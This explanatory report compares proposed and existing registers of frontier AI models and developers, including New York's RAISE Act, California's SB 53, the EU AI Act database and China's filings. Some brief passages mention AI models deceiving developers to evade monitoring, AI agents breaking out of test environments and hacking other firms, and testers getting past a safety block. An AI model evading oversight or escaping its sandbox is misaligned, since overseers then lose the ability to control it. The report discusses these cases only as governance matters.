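# Central registers of AI models, training runs and agents: benefits, data security and concentration of risk

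## What is a central AI register, and what would it contain?

A central AI register is a single official database in which the people who build or run AI must enter specified information about it. An entry may describe a company, a model, the computing job that produced the model, or an AI agent (a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as making purchases or filing documents). The register would let officials look up what exists and who is responsible for it, which is much the same purpose as existing government registers of companies, medicines, chemicals and nuclear material.

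Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that officials knew only what companies chose to disclose and could not tell who was building something more powerful. Under their plan, developers would confidentially tell the government each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model and the data files. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, developed that outline into the most detailed written design. Hadfield co-wrote both documents, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the later one, so the two amount to one body of advocacy.

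Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI governance, points out that software engineers also use "model registry" for a private database in which a developer tracks its own model versions. A central AI register is different from these private databases.

### Licences, incident reports and catalogues

Registration means telling an authority that something exists, while licensing means getting its permission first. McKernon and colleagues want a register without licences or mandatory standards, because they think AI safety tests are still too immature to use in deciding who may release what.

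Registration can come close to licensing. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered large model, and would remove developers who file deceptive entries from the register. An authority with both powers can take a model off the market, which is much of what a licensing authority can do. The remaining difference is that an honest developer can file its entry and go ahead without waiting for approval.

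The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets three reporting duties for frontier developers. A developer must publish a transparency report on its own website when it releases a model, and must report a critical safety incident to a state office within 72 hours. If its group's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. Only the disclosure statement is a register entry, since the transparency report is written for the public and kept on the developer's site, and an incident report records an event. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises developers to track these duties separately.

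Private catalogues of models exist too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) draws on a dataset of notable models that the research organisation compiles from public information. Developers do not have to supply anything, so the dataset leaves out unannounced models and has computation figures for only 44 of about 70 notable base models from 2023. A compulsory register would be meant to fill those gaps.

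### What can be registered, and when

The choice of what to register also determines how early an authority learns about AI development. Registering computing clusters gives the earliest notice, because they exist before the models trained on them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second with very fast internal networks, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. A cluster of that size running at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

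A training run is the computing process, lasting weeks or months, that produces a model from data. A developer can report a run before it starts. The same order required developers to report ongoing and planned runs above 10^26 operations, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) now lists the order as revoked. The European Union's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model crosses, or is certain to cross, its lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

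McKernon and colleagues set the deadline for registering finished models just before public release. China's rules allow ten days after publication for certain algorithms, Convergence Analysis reports. McKernon and colleagues considered earlier entry but rejected it for now because figures filed during development are unreliable and many models are never released. They concede that a model can do harm before release, through a leak or a loss of control during testing. This matters because a register that opens an entry at release contains nothing about models that developers use only internally. New York's law covers part of that gap with regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

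Some registers record uses instead of models. In the European Commission's text of Article 49 of the AI Act, public bodies register themselves and their use of a high-risk system before the use begins. High-risk areas include education, policing and border control. One model could therefore appear in many entries, or in none. Registers can also cover developers. New York requires them to file a new statement every two years, or sooner if ownership or other reported facts change. Agents would need an entry when someone deploys them, and the number of entries and the speed required would make them harder to register than models.

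### Why 10^26 operations

Legislators need a rule for which models are large enough to register, and several have based it on training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to produce the model. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. That is about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 50,000 chips running for ten or eleven weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips seldom run at their rated speed.

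Computation is a practical measure for a register. Developers can estimate it before they start, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. A cloud company can confirm it from the use of its chips without seeing the model's design. Runs that use more computation also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate computing costs of about $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations and $7 million for one of 10^25, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

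The 10^26 threshold came from the 2023 order, whose drafters meant it for future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported reaching it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary, which seems fair as a description of the exact value, since nothing special happens to a model at that point. Heim and Koessler themselves call computation a very crude proxy for risk. More computation tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each relationship is loose. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter, then use tests of the model to decide what its developer must do.

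Proposals also differ on which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. McKernon and colleagues, like the New York law, also include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. When Heim and Koessler wrote, this later training usually took about 1% as much computation as the main run, yet it could improve a model as much as training with five to twenty times more computation would.

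A fixed compute threshold can also be expected to cover more models over time. According to Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, and found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

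Meanwhile, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (2026). A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two years at the slow end of that range, or in about seven months at the fast end. Ansari adds that developers can also gain capability by using more computation when the model runs, which a training threshold doesn't count. So the number of entries grows while dangerous models may fall below the threshold. A filing threshold of 10^26 operations is workable now but will probably be a poor one by 2030 unless legislators change it.

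### The fields, with an invented entry

Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, a model would also qualify if its developer trained it on at least 10^14 tokens (fragments of text or other data), or if it uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time. Parameters, also called model weights, are the numbers learned in training, and many large models use only some of them on any given input. For models that specialise in areas such as biology, nuclear technology or cyberattacks, the computation threshold drops to 10^23.

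The table shows their main fields, filled in for an imaginary model, Heron 2, from an imaginary company, Northfield Models. The right-hand column sorts the fields into four kinds, which build on the proposal's remarks about what is commercially sensitive and what is hazardous.

| What the developer must supply | Entry for Heron 2 | Kind of field |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation: legal name, company number, address, emergency contact; model name, status, release date | Northfield Models Ltd; duty telephone line; Heron family, version 2; on sale since 3 March | Identity |
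| Openness: licence; access to weights, data and code | Closed; customers reach it only through Northfield's service | Identity |
| Size: total and active parameters | 3 trillion in total, 400 billion active | Commercial secret |
| Computation, including later training | 2.0 × 10^26 operations | Commercial secret |
| Training data: amount and types | 60 trillion tokens of text, images and audio | Commercial secret |
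| Architecture: general type, layers, notable innovations | Transformer with 96 layers and a new method for long documents | Commercial secret |
| Hardware: cluster capacity; own machines or a named cloud provider | 5 × 10^19 operations per second, rented from one named provider | Commercial secret and security detail |
| Security: protection of weights, data and code | Two people must approve any copying of the weights | Security detail |
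| Evaluations: methods, scores, successful attacks by testers | Testers got past the block on virus questions in 7 of 200 attempts, by a method set out in an annex | Hazardous finding |
| Uses: main purpose and major alternatives found | Office work and programming; also finds flaws in other firms' software | Identity and hazardous finding |
| Monitoring after release: indicators, alarm levels, responses | Staff review any account with more than 50 flagged requests a day | Security detail |

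Heron 2 qualifies only because of its computation, since it is under the limits for tokens and active parameters. An official can also check whether the figures in the entry are consistent. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. That gives 6 × 400 billion × 60 trillion = 1.44 × 10^26 operations, which leaves about 0.56 × 10^26 of the total for later training. The cluster would need 46 days at full speed to perform the total, which is a plausible minimum. A thief could use the same arithmetic to work out a missing figure.

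The proposal allows a margin of 10% on computation and on total parameters, and 5% on the amount of data. It measures the computation margin against an independent assessment, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing threshold regime has an independent technical means of verifying reported computation. Checking that an entry's figures are consistent with each other, as in the Heron entry, catches careless errors but would not catch a developer who falsified the figures so that they matched.

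McKernon and colleagues deliberately leave two things off their list: the location of data centres, which could help a saboteur, and the sources and copyright status of training data, which developers would fight to keep private. They want the architecture described in enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones, but not enough for anyone to copy it. They are less cautious about evaluations, and want the register to include individual test results where possible, as well as successful attempts to get round safety measures.

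To limit paperwork, a developer could register related versions of a model as one family and file a full new entry only when a version exceeds the family's previous maximum size, computation or data by some margin, such as 20%. The developer would review every entry twice a year. A US proposal of September 2024 called for quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues thought burdensome for little gain.

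### Who may read an entry

Identity fields are the most obvious ones to publish, since a customer or an injured person needs to know whom to approach. McKernon and colleagues would publish even less at first. Anyone could check whether a model is registered, but only approved government staff could read the rest. The EU is more open about high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Article 71* summary describes a mostly public database. The database has a closed section for policing, migration and border control. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise the market can access that section, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

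Companies normally share commercial secrets only with the regulator, which has a duty to keep them confidential. Fewer officials within the regulator should see security details, because most can do their work without knowing how a company guards its weights or how many flagged requests trigger an alarm.

Hazardous findings are harder to confine. A police force or a health agency may need to know that a model helps with viruses, so the findings that most need secrecy also have the strongest case for being shared. New York's law, as published by the State Senate, lets the state office forward incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies at its discretion, and exempts them from public-records requests. McKernon and colleagues favour sharing across borders, especially in emergencies, and point to the International Atomic Energy Agency's database of nuclear material,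 which authorised staff and member states can read. They do not settle which fields of an AI register would be shared with other countries.

A register of this kind can do harm in three ways. Outsiders can steal the entries, or insiders can leak them. The authority that holds the register can use the entries for purposes other than those they were supplied for. If other services depend on the register, for example because businesses must check it before they use a model, its failure can halt all those services at once.

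## Which mandatory AI registers exist in late 2026?

New York, the European Union and China all require some AI companies to file information with an official body, but each collects something different. New York will soon register companies. The EU will register high-risk uses of AI and already requires companies to notify it of the largest models. China lists AI services open to the public. California collects confidential reports but doesn't keep a register. The US federal government proposed a reporting system in 2024, but it never took effect.

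| Regime | Who must file | What, and when | Who can read it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with group revenue over $500 million | Names, addresses, owners and contacts by 1 January 2027; risk summaries every quarter | The public sees a list of filers; officials see the rest | $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement; up to $3 million for some repeated violations |
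| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million | No registration; quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU database | Providers of listed high-risk systems; public bodies that use them | A description of the system or its use, beforehand, under rules that apply from 2 December 2027 | The public, except for policing, migration and border control | For providers, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
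| EU model notification | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | A notification within two weeks | The Commission, which publishes a list of models | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China | Services able to influence public opinion | Algorithm details within ten working days of launch; a security assessment for generative AI | The public sees short entries; the regulator sees the assessments | Up to 100,000 yuan, and suspension |
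| US federal proposal of 2024 (never in force) | Companies with training runs above 10^26 operations or very large clusters | Quarterly reports | The Commerce Department | Criminal penalties under the Defense Production Act |

### New York's register of developers

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), creates the register. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They must also pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The requirement differs from a licence because the section gives officials no power to reject a complete and truthful statement.

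A company may have to file before its model is finished. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Because of the revenue test, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has less than $500 million in sales, counting its affiliates, could train a model of any size and stay off the register. The bill text published by the New York State Senate also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

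In the statement, a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or held such a stake in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more. Suppose the founder of an imaginary company, Northfield Models, holds 40%, a cloud company holds 12%, and an investment fund sold a 7% stake two years ago. Northfield would have to name all three if it were privately held, but no one if it were publicly traded.

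The statute does not require a model's name, size, computation or test results, so most of the Heron 2 entry would be missing from New York's register. The list of fields can grow, however, because the statement must contain whatever information the responsible office requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as broad, so officials could probably add technical fields without new legislation.

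When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the register. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers have until 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, to register.

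#### The confidential reports

The same office receives the more sensitive material by other routes. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the office, a large developer must send a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment it has made of using its models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. National Law Review reports that the Department's guidance makes each summary due within 30 days of the end of the quarter. If the first period is January to March 2027, the first summaries will be due by 30 April.

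Incident reports are much shorter. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Frontier developers of any revenue must file them, and members of the public can also report incidents. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

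The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a complete copy of a developer's best model, the developer might have nothing to report under that heading until someone was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

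#### Who can read the filings, and how the state protects them

From January the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the details of each developer's three contacts. Section 1428 does not specify whether the list will show owners and addresses. It also does not specifically exempt disclosure statements from public-records requests, so a journalist who asked for the ownership details would probably get them unless a general exception in New York's records law applied.

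Incident reports are exempt from disclosure. The quarterly summaries were probably meant to be exempt too, but developers submit them under section 1422, while the exemption covers reports made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". A court would probably protect the summaries anyway, because the same law calls for a confidential channel for them, but a requester could still argue that the exemption doesn't apply.

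The office must take "all reasonable precautions" to keep reports on internal use from unauthorised people, and must limit access to authorised staff. Neither section sets a technical standard, a date for deleting old reports, or a duty to tell developers about a breach, though the Department may have stricter internal rules.

#### Penalties

A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register, so the penalty alone is a weak deterrent.

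Under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the Attorney General can seek larger penalties from a large developer that fails to transmit a required document, up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement looks like a required document, so these penalties could apply to it as well, but it is unclear how the state will read the two provisions together. A spokeswoman gave no details of how it would act against companies that do not register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

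These larger penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the section on violations sets no penalty for failing to do so. Private individuals cannot sue under the act. A new unit in the Attorney General's office will handle part of the enforcement, and EconoTimes reports that it was still hiring in mid-November.

### California and Illinois

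New York's amended law borrows heavily from California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. California also requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. These go to its Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests.

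Unlike New York, California does not require a disclosure statement, so developers report to the state without having to register first. California also gives them 15 days to report a critical incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls some of New York's provisions a marked departure from the Californian model.

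Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. Infobae describes it as similar to the other two laws, but with independent audits of developers' compliance. An audit gives a state some assurance about what a developer does without the state having to hold all the evidence itself. New York doesn't require such audits, although a new state-backed research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks.

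A developer active in all three states will send several offices overlapping accounts of the same risks. New York's law offers some relief if Congress or a federal agency creates an equivalent duty to report incidents. DIGIT could then accept compliance with the federal rule, which would save the developer some drafting, but the developer would still have to send New York a copy of each federal report when filing it.

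### The European Union's database and model notifications

The EU's database covers uses of AI that its AI Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. Under Article 49, the provider (the company that puts a system on the market under its own name) must register itself and the system before the system goes on sale or into use. Public bodies that use the system must also register their use of it.

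Suppose a town's benefits office buys software that ranks claims for investigation. The vendor's entry would give its contact details, the product's name and purpose, a brief description of the data and logic behind it, the countries where it is sold, and the instructions for use. The town's entry would link to the vendor's and summarize the town's assessments of how the software affects people's rights and personal data. A private bank that uses credit-scoring software would not file an entry, but the software's vendor would.

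The database's closed section for policing, migration and border control holds shorter entries, which leave out the description of data and logic and the instructions for use. Someone who broke into it could still learn which products police forces use and for what purpose, but would find less about how they work. Providers of systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, register them with national authorities instead of in the EU database.

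#### The dispute over exempt systems

A provider can decide that its system in a listed area is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow clerical task. The original act allowed this but still required the provider to register the system and summarize its reasons. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for these systems, as part of a package meant to reduce paperwork.

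The argument for dropping the requirement was that companies should not have to register systems that pose little risk. The EU's data protection authorities objected that providers make this judgement about their own products. Without an entry, outsiders could not easily find out that a provider had exempted itself, and providers would have more reason to apply the exemption too broadly. The objection seems the better argument, since nobody else has checked the classification in these cases. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, kept the requirement in a simplified form.

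The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, but the database is mainly for the listed uses. So in late 2026, EU law describes a public register in detail, but there is no general duty yet to enter systems in it.

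#### The largest models

Developers of the largest general-purpose models have had to notify the Commission of them since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The act presumes that a model above the EU's computation threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The developer must include in its notification the information showing that the model has crossed the threshold, and can also argue there that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

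The notification is fairly brief. Developers keep the detailed technical documentation and hand it over when the Commission's AI Office asks for it, so much of the sensitive material stays with them. Developers that have signed up to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice send more, including a report on each model's risks and safeguards around the time of release.

Article 78 of the act lets authorities ask only for data they strictly need. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. New York's reporting sections contain no comparable duty to delete. The EU wording is general, though, and "adequate" leaves the choice of safeguards to the authority that holds the data.

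### China's filings

China has the oldest working register. Since March 2022, companies that run certain recommendation algorithms, such as those behind news feeds, search results and video apps, have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

Providers must file a service if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning that it could shape what people think or help them to organise, regardless of how much computation it uses. A large model that a company used only for its own research could therefore stay outside the system, while a much smaller chatbot would have to be filed. The regulations' stated aims are to protect national security and the public interest and to promote "core socialist values". They also include consumer protections, such as a right to switch off personalised recommendations.

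The regulator extended the system to generative AI in August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the public must file its algorithm and carry out a security assessment. In practice it also waits for official clearance before it launches, so the filing works more like a licence. The assessment covers the sources of the training data and how the service blocks forbidden content. A technical standard from 2024 calls for at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions.

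The public sees only a small part of this. For algorithms, the regulator publishes the company, the product, a short statement of purpose and a filing number. For generative AI services, it publishes little more than the names of the service and the company, the place and date of filing, and the filing number. Only the regulator receives the self-assessments and test materials. The list held 302 generative AI services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. Services that build on another company's approved model can use a lighter local procedure, and the regulator counts them separately.

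Fines for failing to file an algorithm run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $1,400 to $14,000. The regulator can also suspend a service, which is a much greater threat to a company that depends on that service for its income.

### The federal system that the United States dropped

The closest the United States came to a national register was the reporting scheme under Executive Order 14110. Developers whose training runs exceeded a set threshold had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they protected them, and how the model performed in tests by people trying to make it misbehave. Owners of computing clusters above a separate threshold had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The best-known proposal for a register, by McKernon and colleagues, left out location, so the federal scheme would have gathered more dangerous information.

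In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a rule to make these demands routine. Each quarter, a company would report whether it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the size limit, or planned to do either within the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions about the company's models, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The Bureau would therefore have learned about a large training run up to six months before it began, much earlier than under New York's law or the EU's.

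The rule was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The act restricts the publication of confidential business information and makes wilful refusal to comply a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A company spending tens of millions of dollars on a single training run would have worried much more about being prosecuted than about the fine.

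President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the Bureau never issued a final rule. The federal government now has a voluntary review of models before release but no compulsory register, so New York's is the first in the country for frontier developers.

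## What does a register achieve, and what does it cost?

A register is most useful for finding out who is responsible for a model, and officials need only a few fairly harmless facts for that. Advocates also hope it will warn governments of dangerous capabilities. The information needed for that is much more sensitive, and governments can get some of it in other ways. The direct costs look small for companies big enough to have to register.

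### The case for a register

Hadfield and colleagues begin by pointing out that people outside an AI company know little about its models, and that even rival companies can only guess. They consider it undemocratic that only executives who answer to shareholders have a full view of a technology that affects everyone.

McKernon and colleagues set out four purposes for a register. Officials could monitor the most capable models and forecast when new abilities will arrive. They could enforce the law more easily because they would know which models a rule covers and whom to contact. They could also write later rules more precisely, for example by demanding stronger security only for models with certain capabilities.

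The fourth purpose is to build expertise, because the agency running the register would have to employ people who understand AI. McKernon and colleagues therefore want the government to run the register itself. They cite credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft, as warnings about leaving oversight to organizations outside government.

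The most concrete benefit is legal accountability. When a company registers with a state, it names an agent who can accept legal papers for it, so anyone with a claim knows where to send them. McKernon and colleagues want AI developers to be just as easy to reach. Suppose a clinic buys an appointments assistant from a reseller, the assistant sends patients' records to strangers, and the reseller then closes down. If the clinic knows that the assistant runs on Heron 2, it can use the register to find the developer, Northfield Models, and its legal address and emergency contact.

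The clinic would still have to prove that Northfield was at fault. It would also need an official's help under McKernon and colleagues' design, because the public could check only whether a model was registered. The best-known developers are already easy to find, so a register helps most with companies that are new, foreign or obscure.

Hadfield and colleagues add that a register would expose companies that avoid even a simple rule, though they expect nearly everyone who complies to be harmless. Without a duty to register, a company can lawfully train a very large model in secret. The duty makes that secrecy an offence, so investigators can act on it without first showing that the model is dangerous. They would still need other evidence to find the company, such as a cloud provider's records or a tip from an employee, because an evader does not appear in the register.

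### Making customers check

McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on customers to enforce registration, with fines on developers as a second measure. A business would have to check that a model above the threshold was registered before using it. The agency would give each model a unique number and publish a searchable list, and the developer would receive a digital certificate and a logo to display. A business that used an unregistered model would face a fine based on the scale of its use and, for a large organisation, its turnover. The duty to check could start 6 to 12 months after the register opened, to give businesses time to learn about it.

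Similar rules exist in other industries. Banks must verify who their customers are, and American pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug. The approach needs fewer inspectors than fines alone, because buyers have their own reason to check. It could also work on a foreign developer that would ignore a fine but wants to keep its customers.

But customers cannot see how much computation a developer used. Suppose a supplier offers the clinic a model called Kestrel, which is not on the list. Kestrel may be too small to need registration, or its developer may be hiding a large model. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to solve this by guaranteeing in contracts with big clients that a model is registered or does not need to be. That should work for a phone maker with a legal department, but a small clinic would have to trust its supplier.

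The rule also does not affect models without customers. A developer that uses a model only for its own research has no sales to lose, and a criminal who downloads published model weights will not look for a certificate. The registration logo could also mislead the public into thinking a model is safe, even though the agency has not tested it. McKernon and colleagues warn that weak safety tests can have the same effect.

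New York requires large developers to file. The penalty clause in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* refers to "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current filing, but the state would probably struggle to use it against customers because they have nothing to file.

### What information does each purpose need?

McKernon and colleagues would exclude any information not clearly linked to the register's purposes. The table applies that test to each purpose, with legal accountability separated from the rest of enforcement.

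| Purpose | What officials need | What might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding who is responsible | Company name, address, contacts and model name | Very little, since someone must keep the details current |
| Enforcing a rule | Whether the model meets the rule's criteria | A signed declaration, with evidence on request |
| Monitoring dangerous capabilities | Test results, successful attacks, security measures and internal uses | Public reports for the main findings, and documents on request |
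| Writing later rules | Trends in size, computation and openness | Ranges or totals in place of exact figures |
| Building expertise | Detailed technical material to study | Testing models alongside the developer's staff |

The identity fields in the Heron 2 entry are enough to find the responsible company. New York's disclosure statement contains little more than these fields and the names of owners.

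It is harder to show that a register improves monitoring, because some of the information is already due to appear in public reports, which officials can read without one. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, a developer's report on a new model must cover its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

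Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. An official watching for dangerous capabilities would often want those passages most. Northfield might disclose in its public report that testers sometimes got past Heron 2's block on virus questions, but it would leave out how they did it.

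An official could ask Northfield for the missing pages, much as the EU's AI Office can ask for technical documentation. This keeps most of the sensitive material with the developer, but officials have to know what to ask for, and they may lose days in an emergency. They could also miss patterns across companies. If testers at three companies found the same weakness, each company would know only about its own model, while an agency with all three results could see that the problem was general.

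This is the best argument for collecting sensitive findings centrally. It does not justify collecting everything, because a short standard summary of each weakness's type and severity would probably reveal the same pattern without disclosing the method of attack.

California is trying to get the monitoring benefits of a register without having one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the state's law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. According to the paper, California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also collects confidential risk summaries, so it holds sensitive information even without a register.

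Monitoring also tends to require more information over time. An October 2026 proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such disclosures could show that AI was speeding up its own development, but a rival could also learn a good deal from them about how a company does its research.

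### What have existing registers achieved?

McKernon and colleagues argue mostly by analogy with registers of medicines, chemicals, nuclear material and dangerous germs. Those registers usually come with stronger powers than registration alone. The US programme for dangerous germs and toxins inspects the laboratories on its register and runs background checks on key staff. The EU's chemicals system requires special authorisation for the most worrying substances. If these systems prevent accidents, it is hard to tell how much the registers themselves contribute. The AI register that McKernon and colleagues propose would start without licences or mandatory standards, so it could achieve much less.

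Several cities, including Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York, keep registers of the algorithms their governments use. New York City's began with a mayoral order in 2019. It covers tools that rely on complex data analysis, support an agency's decisions and have a material effect on the public. At first, each entry gave the agency, the tool's name, purpose and general function, and the date the agency began using it. The city later added the type of model, details of the training data, and whether the tool stored identifying information.

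The city's experience shows that a government can publish plain descriptions of its software and add to them over time. It is less useful as a guide to registering frontier models, because a city agency describing its own tool on the mayor's orders has fewer trade secrets to protect than a private developer and no regulator to fear. Even a long list of entries would not show that anyone had used them to challenge a bad decision.

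China's list of generative AI services more than doubled in 2025, which is better evidence that companies will register. The growth suggests that they register when their access to customers depends on it, and this supports McKernon and colleagues' plan to enforce registration through buyers. We cannot tell from these numbers whether the services became safer.

### Objections

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the 2024 federal proposal's reliance on computing thresholds. Omaar argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that such thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects.

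Omaar is right that capable models can fall below a threshold. McKernon and colleagues propose a lower threshold for specialised models, which should catch some biology models, and they would add capability tests once these are good enough. Until then, the register would miss a small general model that gained the same abilities through better training methods.

The burden on open-source projects depends on where the threshold is. Few volunteer projects will reach 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimate would cost $70 million. At the same price per operation, a run at the lower limit of 10^23 costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The objection is therefore much stronger for the specialised models than for frontier models.

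McKernon and colleagues accept that thresholds become outdated and need continual revision. They want a new family entry for any model released more than two years after its family was first registered, because a newer model of the same size could be far more capable. This would keep existing entries current but would not cover models that never reach the threshold. An agency could change the threshold faster than a legislature could, but it could also widen the register without a vote.

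A register would still be useful if only honest companies complied, as some critics expect, because a well-meaning company can also lose control of a model or let someone steal it. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) refers to several cases in which developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. A register would help officials contact developers like these quickly, even if it missed a few that were hiding.

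Critics also fear that registration will lead to licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that a register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, restricted access and compulsory off-switches among the measures it could later support. Hadfield and colleagues call a register a foundational step towards licensing where lawmakers see a need. When Governor Hochul introduced the New York office's first full-time employee, she raised the possibility of an AI "kill switch". The critics' prediction is therefore reasonable, but it counts against a register only if licensing would be a mistake, and a register would give lawmakers better information for deciding that.

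Officials also may not understand what they receive. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that regulators find descriptions of a model's architecture hard to interpret and verify, which gives companies a reason to keep them vague. Checking a company's security would take a team of specialists or outside contractors. An agency that cannot do this work takes on the risk of holding the information but gets little benefit from it.

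### What New York is spending

New York's office is still building its staff. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, became its first full-time hire in September 2026, seven weeks before the registration portal opened. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Department of Financial Services staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already at work, and that more full-time employees would follow. This staffing is probably enough to process names and addresses, but judging quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk is much harder.

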